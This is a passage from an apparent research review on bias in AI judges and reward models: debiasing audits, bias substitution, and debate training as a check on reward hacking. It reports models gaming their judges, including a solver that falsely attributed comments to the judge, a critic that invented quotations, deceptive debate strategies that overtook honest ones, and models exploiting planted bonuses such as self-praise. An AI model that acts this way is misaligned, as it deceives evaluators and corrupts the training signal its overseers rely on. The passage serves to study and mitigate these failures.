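Overcorrection is easier to see when the target is the human rate of preference rather than zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing training pairs for reward models and had GPT-4o add a feature to the rejected answer. They fine-tuned four reward models on 500 to 1,000 altered examples for each feature, then compared the models' choices with the majority view of three people on about 100 pairs per feature. Average miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a model disagreed with the majority, fell from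 39.4% to 32.5%.

Two of the five features account for the whole improvement. Changes are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Feature | Change in how often models preferred it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
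| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists and structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The intervals treat the results before and after training as separate samples, but both come from the same pairs, so a paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals.

Before training, the models chose structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often. Training lowered both rates, and disagreement with people seems to have risen slightly. An audit that counted only how often a model preferred the feature would have recorded an improvement in all five rows. A lower rate is therefore not always better, although human preference is a weaker standard for judges of debates.

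Using RATE, Reber and colleagues found that the length bias of the NCSOFT reward model described earlier had improved less than a simple comparison suggested. They also found another possible side effect, a new penalty for complexity. The two findings may be connected. Long answers are often complex, so a model that starts penalizing complexity will give them lower scores even if its response to length itself has barely changed.

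Zhou and colleagues also trained reward models on OffsetBias, the dataset used to train the NCSOFT model. The share of correct verdicts that became wrong fell only from 33.3% to 29.6% for Qwen and from 31.2% to 27.7% for Llama. Their measure differs from RATE's, so the effect sizes can't be compared, but both studies suggest that this data helps less than hoped.

### A judge that always declares a tie

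A judge that always declares a tie would pass every test of insensitivity to presentation. Debiasing can push a judge partway toward this behavior, which will look like progress in an audit that measures only insensitivity.

Usami and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B as a judge on pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist requirements. It named a winner in 25.8% of verdicts, and a stricter prompt reduced this to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the stricter prompt cut the share of verdicts for the better answer from 94.0% to 50.0%. The verdicts that no longer favored the better answer became ties.

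| Judge | Names a winner when answers are equal | Finds the better answer when the difference is small |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, standard prompt | 25.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, stricter prompt | 0% | 50.0% |
| A judge that always declares a tie | 0% | 0% |

Anyone who reported only the middle column would describe the stricter prompt as a complete success.

The experiment can't establish why detection fell. The judge may have been as sensitive to the differences as before but required a larger one before naming a winner, or the stricter prompt may have made it less sensitive to them. To find out which, the researchers would need to test several degrees of strictness and several sizes of difference, but they used two prompts and tested the stricter one at only a few sizes. The experiment also used only ten invented tasks, and the researchers did not randomize the order of the prompts,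 so something else could have changed between the two sets of verdicts.

A second experiment fixed some of these problems. It used 102 questions from the RewardBench 2 collection, with one answer labeled better than the other, and randomized the schedule for two judges. The strict prompt told the judges to choose an answer only if it had a "material quality advantage" and to treat small differences in style or wording as a tie. Usami and colleagues later ran two more judges on the same questions without the full randomization. Each judge gave 204 verdicts with each prompt:

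| Judge | Prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| | Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| | Strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 185 | 1 | 18 |
| | Strict | 183 | 2 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 182 | 12 | 10 |
| | Strict | 177 | 15 | 12 |

(One reply from Qwen2.5-32B with the strict prompt was unreadable.)

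With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B became more cautious, and when it named a winner it was right 88% of the time, up from 83%. Qwen3.6-35B made more mistakes and also declared more ties. The other two judges hardly changed. A strict prompt therefore doesn't always make a judge much worse, but the auditor has to measure its effect on each judge.

The strict prompt also made Qwen2.5-32B more sensitive to answer order. Its success rate fell from 87.3% to 46.1% in one order, but only from 77.5% to 71.6% in the other. An instruction aimed at style can evidently affect a judge's behavior in other ways, though the researchers can't rule out that the sequence of requests had some influence.

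An auditor should therefore report both how often a judge responds to a change that shouldn't matter and how often the same judge, with the same prompt, responds to one that should. Each rate needs an interval and a standard fixed in advance. Usami and colleagues required the upper limit for false preferences to be below 5% and the lower limit for finding the better answer to be at least 75%. Qwen2.5-32B met the first standard with both prompts, with an upper limit of 2.9%. It met the second only with the neutral prompt, where its lower limit was 77.9%, compared with 53.9% for the strict prompt.

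An audit of debates could measure the second rate by deleting the strongest piece of evidence from a speech. Debiasing has failed if the judge no longer responds to jargon but also no longer notices that the gardener's key is missing from the argument.

The report should count ties and wrong verdicts separately, because they do different amounts of harm. With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B gave 19 fewer wrong verdicts and 66 more ties. If the unreadable reply counts as a mistake, the strict prompt is better only if a tie does less than about 27% as much harm as a wrong verdict. That could be true when a person reviews every tie. It is less likely in training, where a tie on a debate with a real winner gives the honest debater no advantage.

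*Bias-bounded evaluation* aims at a mathematical guarantee by measuring how far chosen alterations move a judge's scores, then adding enough random noise that an effect of that size is hard to distinguish from chance. The guarantee can cover only the kinds of alteration that someone measured, on texts like those in the sample. The noise also hides real differences in quality, so the auditor still has to report how often the judge picks the better side. Noise that averages zero doesn't remove an average effect. If jargon adds half a point to a speech's score, it still does so on average after the noise is added, and a debater trained on thousands of verdicts could learn to exploit that.

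### Whether stronger judges need less correction

Stronger judges seem to resist misleading presentation better when one answer is clearly worse. Zhou and colleagues tested eleven judges that give written verdicts, all from 2025 or earlier. Four of them (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2) were more than 80% accurate on the original pairs, and alterations made 10% to 12% of their correct verdicts wrong. The other seven were at most 76% accurate, and alterations made 22% to 42% of their correct verdicts wrong.

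The real gap may be even wider, because some of those changes are probably noise. The study has no repeat runs to measure this, but it counts changes in both directions. Across 4,504 pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of 2 points of accuracy. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, a net loss of more than 21 points. For most of the biases, however, the test includes only altered pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the better answer, which probably favors strong judges that reason like Gemini.

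Even the strongest judges were vulnerable to particular styles. Attractive formatting changed 22% of Claude's correct verdicts to incorrect ones, and extra length did the same to 30.5% of o4-mini's. A low average therefore doesn't rule out a style that works well against a particular judge.

Accuracy did not reliably predict robustness among reward models. Two models built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.1% and 83.0% on the original pairs, yet the alterations flipped 23.3% of one model's correct verdicts and only 11.4% of the other's. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the more robust model's larger and cleaner training data. When they applied their own debiasing to Qwen2.5 models of increasing size, larger judges that write out their verdicts were more robust, but size made little difference for reward models.

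*Judging the Judges* found no advantage for stronger judges in its Markdown test. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people more often than any other judge under the plain prompt, and it had the strongest preference for Markdown, at 76 points. Llama-3.3-70B agreed almost as often and had a preference of 40 points, while GPT-4o's was only 10. With five judges, this could easily be a coincidence, but it is still a reason not to assume that a capable judge is neutral.

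The results may differ because the two studies used different kinds of answer pairs. In JudgeBiasBench, one answer is better, so a capable judge can find the flaw in the other and ignore how it looks. The Markdown pairs have the same content, so even a capable judge has no reason to prefer either answer. If this explanation is right, a stronger judge should need less correction in debates where it can check the claims itself, but its ability would protect it much less from presentation bias where it can't.

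Yin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 was 99.0% accurate when the wrong answer sounded confident and 97.6% when it was well formatted. Most of those questions were about common misconceptions or school mathematics, which Claude could check. Its accuracy was only 78.8% when the wrong answer cited invented research, which is harder to check. The warning against citations raised accuracy by 24 points for Gemma and 12 for Claude, the stronger judge, but Claude still chose the wrong answer in 9.4% of cases.

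## What happens when an optimizer chooses the presentation

In all of these tests, a researcher chose the styles and then measured the judge's response. Debaters in training aren't limited to a researcher's list, and they learn to use more of whatever wins. A developer who generates 64 drafts of a speech and keeps the one the judge scores highest is also selecting for style, even if unintentionally. A judge can show no average response to a style, as with the jargon that flipped ten verdicts each way, and still reward a debater that uses it only when it helps. The advantage grows when the debater has many styles to choose from.

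### Average effects and selected effects

Suppose an auditor tests eight changes of style, such as adding jargon or numbering the steps, in debates that are otherwise even. Each change helps the speaker in some debates and hurts in others, and its effects follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds. An effect of 0.5 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 62%, and an effect of −0.5 lowers it to 38%. Because the gains and losses cancel out across debates, every change has a net verdict shift of zero, and the judge would pass all eight equivalence tests in a large enough audit.

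Now suppose a debater can tell which of the eight changes will work best in each debate. If the eight effects are independent, the largest is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the debater gains

0.5 × 1.42 ≈ 0.71 log-odds.

This turns an even chance into 1/(1 + e^(−0.71)), or about 67%. The formula is the logistic function, which reward models commonly use to convert the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer one of them, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

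The gain keeps growing as the debater gets more changes to choose from, though more and more slowly:

| Changes to choose from | Average gain in log-odds | Chance of winning an even debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 57% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 67% |
| 64 | 1.17 | 76% |

A real debater would probably fall short of 67%, because the calculation assumes perfect knowledge of what works. If the debater's predictions correlate at 0.5 with the true effects, the gain halves and the chance of winning is 59%. The changes may also overlap. If several work by making the speaker sound like an expert, they will tend to succeed in the same debates, and a correlation of 0.5 between their effects would reduce the chance from 67% to 62%. A side that already wins 90% of the time would rise only to about 95%. If the opponent selects equally well, neither side gains on average.

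In one respect, the calculation understates what a debater can gain, because it allows only one change per speech. If the effects are additive, a debater who uses every change that helps in a given debate gains 1.6 log-odds on average and wins about 80% of debates that would otherwise be even.

An auditor can estimate the gain from selection. For each debate, the judge reads all eight versions several times, the auditor picks the version that wins most often, and the judge then reads that version again. The auditor counts only the new readings, because picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the effect. If a judge decided every debate by tossing a coin and read each version once, at least one of the eight versions would win in 255 of every 256 debates on average.

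Selection also works on real judges: *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) reports that adaptively chosen style edits raised the scores that AI judges gave.

### The audit distribution and the optimized distribution

The *audit distribution* is the set of texts on which an auditor tests the judge. The *optimized distribution* is the set of texts that a model produces after training or selection to win the judge's approval. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what happens on the optimized distribution when tests on the audit distribution indicate that a developer has removed a bias. They write about reward models and chatbot answers, but a debate judge has the same role in training when its verdicts serve as rewards.

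Training usually rewards a model for high scores and penalizes it for moving away from the model it started as. The ideal result of this kind of training is

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(score/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer becomes more likely if it scores well, but an answer that the starting model would almost never give may stay rare. The optimized distribution therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the judge.

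The result of optimization also depends on the size of the differences in score, not just the order of the scores. If debiasing halves every difference, the judge still ranks every pair of answers the same way, so its accuracy and flip rate don't change, and an audit that counts only verdicts can't detect the halving. But the model will train as if the KL penalty weight β had doubled, and will stay closer to where it started.

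A statistical correction for length fits an equation to the scores on the audit distribution, such as

score ≈ g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + … ,

and subtracts the length term. On the audited texts, the corrected score has no remaining linear dependence on length. That is guaranteed by the arithmetic, so a test of length bias on the same texts will always look like a success. The optimized texts may have different lengths, and their length may go along with different features, so the correction may no longer fit. Lamparth and colleagues call this the measurement-versus-optimization gap.

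### What can happen when a developer removes one bias

Lamparth and colleagues classify the results by comparing a model trained with the original judge to one trained with the debiased judge. They check whether the true quality of the answers or the average level of any other irrelevant feature has changed.

| True quality | Other irrelevant features stay the same | At least one other irrelevant feature changes |
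|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, or because the feature was a sign of something useful, since longer answers, for example, may be more complete. The developer can distinguish these two causes by subtracting only part of the estimated bias. If some partial correction gives better answers than no correction, the developer had subtracted too much. If none does, the feature was probably useful for judging the answers.

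The definition of "bias substitution" counts a change in an irrelevant feature in either direction, whether or not the judge rewards that feature. For example, if a model trained to write shorter answers also becomes less polite, and politeness is on the list of irrelevant features, the result counts as contaminated success or as substitution even if politeness never affected the judge's scores. The label alone doesn't show that the model has stopped exploiting one weakness and started exploiting another, despite what the term suggests.

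The outcome can also depend on which texts the developer used to estimate the bias. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a judge whose response to a feature followed a curve instead of a straight line. The estimated effect was +1.0 when the audited texts had an average amount of the feature and −1.4 when they had 1.5 standard deviations less. With the same judge and starting model, subtracting the first estimate led to harmful substitution, while subtracting the second led to contaminated success.

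### Why no audit score can separate the outcomes

In the paper's main theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that, for a single judge, debiasing method and audit distribution, there are four starting models that lead to four different outcomes: successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Every score an auditor could calculate from the audit distribution is identical in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audited text.

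A small example, built like the one in their proof, shows why. Suppose a judge adds one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and quality, though only quality should count. The developer removes the points for length. In the starting model's answers, confidence and quality are unrelated, but length may be correlated with either. With β = 1, the changes in the trained model's average answer are as follows, in standard deviations:

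| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting model's longer answers are better and less confident. Rewarding length in training therefore also pushed the model towards better, less confident answers. Removing that reward removes this side effect, so the answers become worse and more confident.

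The judge is the same in all four rows, so any test of the judge alone must give the same result for each. That includes a counterfactual perturbation audit, because its rewrites become part of the audit distribution. Adding more styles to the audit or testing several biases at once doesn't change this.

The theorem concerns only guarantees. It doesn't show how often debiasing goes wrong in practice, or that audit scores are useless for predicting what will happen. It also assumes that all four starting models are audited on the same distribution of texts, which can't match the answers of all four. An auditor who instead took the test texts from the model about to be trained would see the correlations in the table and, in this simple case, could predict whether confidence and quality would rise or fall. Such predictions presumably become less reliable the more training changes the model.

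### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, to get high scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in the answer. They trained four models at each setting, for 600 steps each.

To measure confidence and factual accuracy, researchers asked each model 1,000 trivia questions and had it state the probability that each answer was right. Another AI model graded the answers. They also gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

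| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Stated confidence | Trivia accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 80% (78–82) | 56% (53–58) | 61% |
| 4 points | 188 | 82% (80–83) | 52% (47–57) | 61% |
| 8 points | 170 | 84% (82–85) | 41% (29–52) | 62% |

With the larger penalty, the models got far more trivia questions wrong and were slightly more confident in their answers. Their stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these changes, because the answers got shorter with no loss of accuracy on that test. Ordinary training is unlikely to be the cause, because the models trained without a penalty had almost the same confidence and trivia accuracy as the original chatbot. With the 4-point penalty, the changes were small enough to be chance.

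Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at 8 points as harmful substitution. Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages caveats and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the reward model had made these models more confident. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, but only 4 of those 19 points came from higher confidence, and the rest came from lower accuracy. The penalty may have made the models worse at answering open questions in some other way, with the rise in confidence as a minor side effect. The researchers also didn't check whether the models had started to refuse more questions.

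The penalties were also round numbers, not estimates of how much the reward model favored length. A correction fitted to the reward model's actual bias might have been smaller and done less harm. Not every tracked feature got worse. As far as the data can show, the models were no more likely than before to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

The experiment still gives developers a good reason to measure more than the feature they set out to fix. A debater under a similar penalty might save words by dropping hedges such as "probably", which are part of the content.

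### Length corrections that pass the audit and fail under selection

A second experiment tested published corrections for length bias. For each question, Lamparth and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers, and a reward model picked the best one. They did this with five reward models, before and after correcting each for length.

One correction fits a smooth curve of score against length across all questions, then subtracts the curve from the scores. It worked very well by the usual measure, which is the correlation between score and length across the whole set of answers. On general chatbot questions, the average absolute correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

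Selection only compares answers to the same question, so the relevant correlation is between length and reward model score among those answers. The table gives that correlation, along with how often the answer chosen after the correction beat the one chosen before it on a measure that adjusts for length.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate against the uncorrected choice |
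|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

All three Skywork models went from preferring longer answers to preferring shorter ones, and in two of them the new length bias was stronger than the original. The effects on quality were small, with two models significantly worse and two significantly better. On school mathematics problems, the correction instead left all five models preferring longer answers, and the share of RM-RB2's chosen answers that were right fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

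The other correction compares long and short answers to the same question, finds the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates them, and removes it. On the general questions, this brought the correlation closer to zero for all five models. The chosen answers improved for four of them, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, but the win rate for the fifth, RM-RB2, was 46.2%. Three of the paper's authors helped develop this method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The two methods differ in several ways, but the result suggests that developers should estimate a bias from the same kind of comparison that the optimizer will exploit. For a debate judge, that means comparing speeches within a debate, since the judge never chooses between speeches from different debates.

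### What evidence would be enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can tell successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. It is enough to train one model with the original judge and another with the debiased judge, then measure the true quality of both models' answers and the average level of every irrelevant feature.

This is close to true by definition, because the paper defines the outcomes by those measurements. It is useful because it specifies what to measure and on which texts. Lamparth and colleagues recommend briefly training a model with the debiased judge, or having the judge select from many answers, and repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families. The developer should track length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as quality. Whoever assesses quality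 should use different criteria from the judge's. Otherwise, a model that has learned to exploit the judge's criteria will appear to have improved. The developer should also report how widely the judge's scores vary before and after debiasing, to reveal any change of scale.

No list of irrelevant features is complete. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a developer can certify only that no substitution occurred among the features it measured. Their definitions also use averages. If a model becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, its average confidence may not change, just as verdict flips in opposite directions can produce a net shift of zero. True quality is hardest to measure on the questions for which people most need debate, so a developer would have to use questions with known answers and hope that the results carry over to the others.

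Published work rarely includes this evidence. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing biases in reward models and in related training methods:

- In 5, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests of length corrections.
- In 12, quality improved after training or selection, but the authors didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution.
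- In 13, the authors didn't measure the effect of debiasing on the quality of a trained model's answers, or didn't separate it from other effects.

None of the 30 papers reported enough to certify successful mitigation. The methods may still have worked, and many of the 12 probably did make models better. One of these is by Srivastava and colleagues, who expanded a reward model's training data using quality criteria written by a language model. Training with their reward model raised a chatbot's win rate on a standard test from 52.4% to 59.9%. They also reported answer length and, in a separate selection test, a rise of less than one point in how often the model refused harmless requests. They did not report confidence, and neither did any of the other 29 papers.

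### Why equal biases can carry unequal risks

An audit usually ranks biases by size, which would be a good guide to risk if debaters always found the largest bias first and exploited it fully. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when several biases have the same size.

CHERRL is a training environment in which an AI judge scores each answer against a list of criteria, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature. Each training run rewarded only one of four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a specific output format. The researchers recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could see when a model began to raise its score through the bonus instead of by doing the task better.

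They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with each bonus on two kinds of task, instruction following and health questions. An audit that added the feature to existing answers would have measured the same effect, 0.5 points, in all eight settings, provided the addition didn't change the ordinary score. The results of training were very different:

| Task | Feature rewarded | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio | Score on a test of the task |
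|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Output format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Blessings | Never | | |
| Health | Output format | Never | | |

For comparison, models trained without any bonus scored 47.4 on the health test and 33.3 on the instruction test. "Never" means the model had not exploited the bonus by the end of training. The starting step is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on how much exploitation counts as a start. Wang and colleagues tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. The choice of thresholds made little difference for most runs, but for the output format the starting step ranged from 301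 to 443.

Wang and colleagues use *discoverability* to mean how easily a model finds a bias. They attribute it to whether the feature tends to accompany good answers early in training. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. For self-praise on instructions it was 0.53, so the odds of an answer containing self-praise were about half as high among successful answers as among unsuccessful ones. Ordinary training makes a feature more common if it accompanies success, even before the model has learned anything about the bonus, and discourages it if it accompanies failure.

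Within each task, a higher odds ratio always went with earlier exploitation, which fits this explanation. With three runs per task, that could be a coincidence. The judge that decided which answers were successful is also an AI model with its own biases, so a high odds ratio may partly reflect that judge's preference for the feature.

The odds ratio can't account for a feature the model hardly ever produces. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why the model never exploited blessings in the instruction task or the output format in the health task. The formula for the ideal trained model shows how much the starting frequency can matter. If a style adds a fixed bonus *b* to any answer's score, training multiplies the odds of using it by e^(*b*/β). With a bonus of 0.5 and, say, β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 148. A style the starting model uses in 5% of its answers would end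 up in 89% of them, while one it uses once in 10,000 answers would end up in only about 1.5%. In practice the rarer style might end up even less common, because a model can't learn from a bonus it never receives.

*Exploitability* is how fast a model makes use of a bias once it has found it. In five of the six runs with exploitation, the feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was the output format. To find out why, Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature 300 times. It succeeded in every attempt with the required words, 99% with blessings and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the format. A model can't quickly exploit a style that is hard for it to write, but the evidence for this is a single slow run, though that run was about equally slow when the researchers repeated it with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

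A larger bonus made models discover a bias sooner, so measuring its size in an audit still matters. But an auditor could learn more about the risk by also checking, before training begins, how often the debater already uses the style, whether it uses the style more when it argues well, and whether it can produce the style on request. The results apply only to the debater tested, because a more capable model might easily write the format that Qwen3-4B struggled with.

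Self-praise was the last bias to appear on both tasks, and its bonus lowered test scores more than any other, by 11.3 points on health and 9.6 on instructions compared with training without a bonus. A developer who followed the advice to train a model briefly with the debiased judge and stopped after 400 steps would have missed this bias on both tasks.

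## How well tests predict a judge's robustness to optimized debaters

The experiments with length penalties and planted bonuses each trained a single model to score well with a judge. In a debate, a second model competes against the first. It can point out that a polished speech contains no evidence, or polish its own speeches. Either response could make the judge's residual sensitivity to presentation less harmful than an audit suggests. But training also rewards the opponent for winning, so it may learn to mislead the judge instead.

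### When style cancels out

A style that costs nothing to use, such as a confident tone, cancels out when both debaters use it equally well. But many styles do cost something, because they take up words that could have gone to evidence. Suppose each debater has room for three paragraphs. The side that is right has three pieces of evidence and the side that is wrong has one. Each piece fills a paragraph and adds 0.6 to the log-odds of winning. A debater can also fill a paragraph with jargon. If both do whatever helps them most, the result depends on how much the judge likes jargon:

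| Log-odds gained per paragraph of jargon | Right side's paragraphs | Wrong side's paragraphs | Right side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 evidence | 1 evidence | 77% |
| 0.3 | 3 evidence | 1 evidence, 2 jargon | 65% |
| 0.8 | 3 jargon | 3 jargon | 50% |

When a paragraph of jargon is worth 0.3, only the wrong side uses it, because that side has run out of evidence, and the right side loses 12 points as a result. When jargon is worth more than evidence, both sides use only jargon. Its effects cancel, but the judge hears no evidence, so the verdict is no better than chance. An audit that added the same jargon to both speeches would find no effect in any of these cases.

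An opponent can limit the damage by exposing the jargon, but that also takes words. Suppose the right side gives up one piece of evidence to explain that two of the other side's paragraphs have no content, and the judge then ignores them. If jargon is worth 0.5 a paragraph, this raises the right side's chance of winning from 55% to 65%. If jargon is worth 0.3, the gain from exposing it exactly offsets the loss of the evidence. So a small bias may survive in debate because an opponent does at least as well by presenting evidence as by pointing the bias out.

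Liu and colleagues could not measure how much an opponent's reply helps in their experiment with human judges, because they kept the opponent's speeches fixed. A follow-up could add a version in which the opponent reads the restyled speech and replies to it. Any reduction in the shift towards the restyled side would show how much the reply helped. Their data hint that an opponent could help by directing the judge back to the physical evidence. Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though that may only mean that some stories had clearer physical evidence.

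The jargon example assumes that the weaker side relies more on style. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support for this. Four AI models debated 145 moral and opinion questions, and they won more often when they defended the position they had favored beforehand. But when another model compared a debater's arguments for the two positions, it rated the ones that went against the debater's own view higher, especially for clarity and relevance. Perhaps the debaters wrote better when they had a weaker case, though not enough to win as often. However, the questions had no correct answers, and clarity can come from better reasoning as well as better style.

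### What an opponent does during training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In some runs the judge saw only the solution. In others, the model in training also played a critic and argued that the solution was wrong. The critic's reward was high when the solver's was low.

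Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments falsely attributed to someone else, such as the judge. It also began using authoritative language. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts but did not start impersonating the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. An audit of this judge on single solutions would probably have overstated how well a solver could exploit it in a debate.

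The critic was harder to control. In early runs with no word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for length. They don't report a padding test, so the extra objections in longer critiques may explain some of the advantage. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this outcome, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. At 150 words, the critic began using bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

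Kenton and colleagues also tried a weakened judge, which had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first. The critic invented quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and added bold type and capitals. When the solver was allowed to reply, it also used bold type, capitals and accusations. Yet the judge's verdicts were more accurate with the reply than without it, and the judge focused more on the mathematics.

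That is the closest example of styles canceling out in a real training run. But the reply also let the solver correct false claims, so matching the critic's style may have contributed little to the improvement.

A judge can also get worse while the solver's answers improve. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by another group in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. They suspect that the problems were too easy for that group's models. Either way, a developer who tracks only the solver's accuracy could miss a growing weakness in the judge.

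### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges?

Earlier researchers mostly asked whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. They wrote several drafts of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that a GPT-4 judge rated most persuasive. This selection made judges more accurate, apparently because it helped debaters more when they defended the correct answer.

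In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate copies of itself. They first trained a judge to give well-calibrated probabilities because, as Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in an earlier study had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. The new judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became more skilled, but the researchers found no significant improvement when a single adviser argued without an opponent.

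Both results are encouraging, but the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read. Debaters in that position learn to win partly by finding the best quotations, and the correct side usually has better ones. When the judge can see all the evidence, debaters have less to gain from searching for quotations and may rely more on style.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used the same kind of reading task but evolved the debaters' instructions instead of training the model. They began with 35 short strategies in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. Over 20 generations, the strategies competed in tournaments and a language model wrote variations on the winners. In one experiment, the strategies' ratings correlated at 0.892 with the judge's accuracy on new questions. In another, rational strategies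 led for most of the run, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only ten questions and includes a family of deliberately bad strategies. Those strategies alone could produce a high correlation even if persuasiveness and accuracy were unrelated among the others. Reedi and colleagues also measured accuracy by having two copies of the same strategy debate each other, so the effects of a shared style could cancel. A deceptive strategy that often beats an honest opponent might therefore look harmless on this test.

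Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to 28 programming, proof and puzzle problems, and had a weaker model judge them with and without a critic. Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest could make the chosen answers less accurate. Adding a critic reduced this problem on the programming and proof tasks. Also selecting the most persuasive critiques made no clear difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

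Results for AI judges may not carry over to people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about science and technology. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges with no assigned view, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5%.

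None of this work measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on style by rewriting speeches with the content held fixed:

| Study | How it optimized the debaters | What it measured or controlled about style |
|---|---|---|
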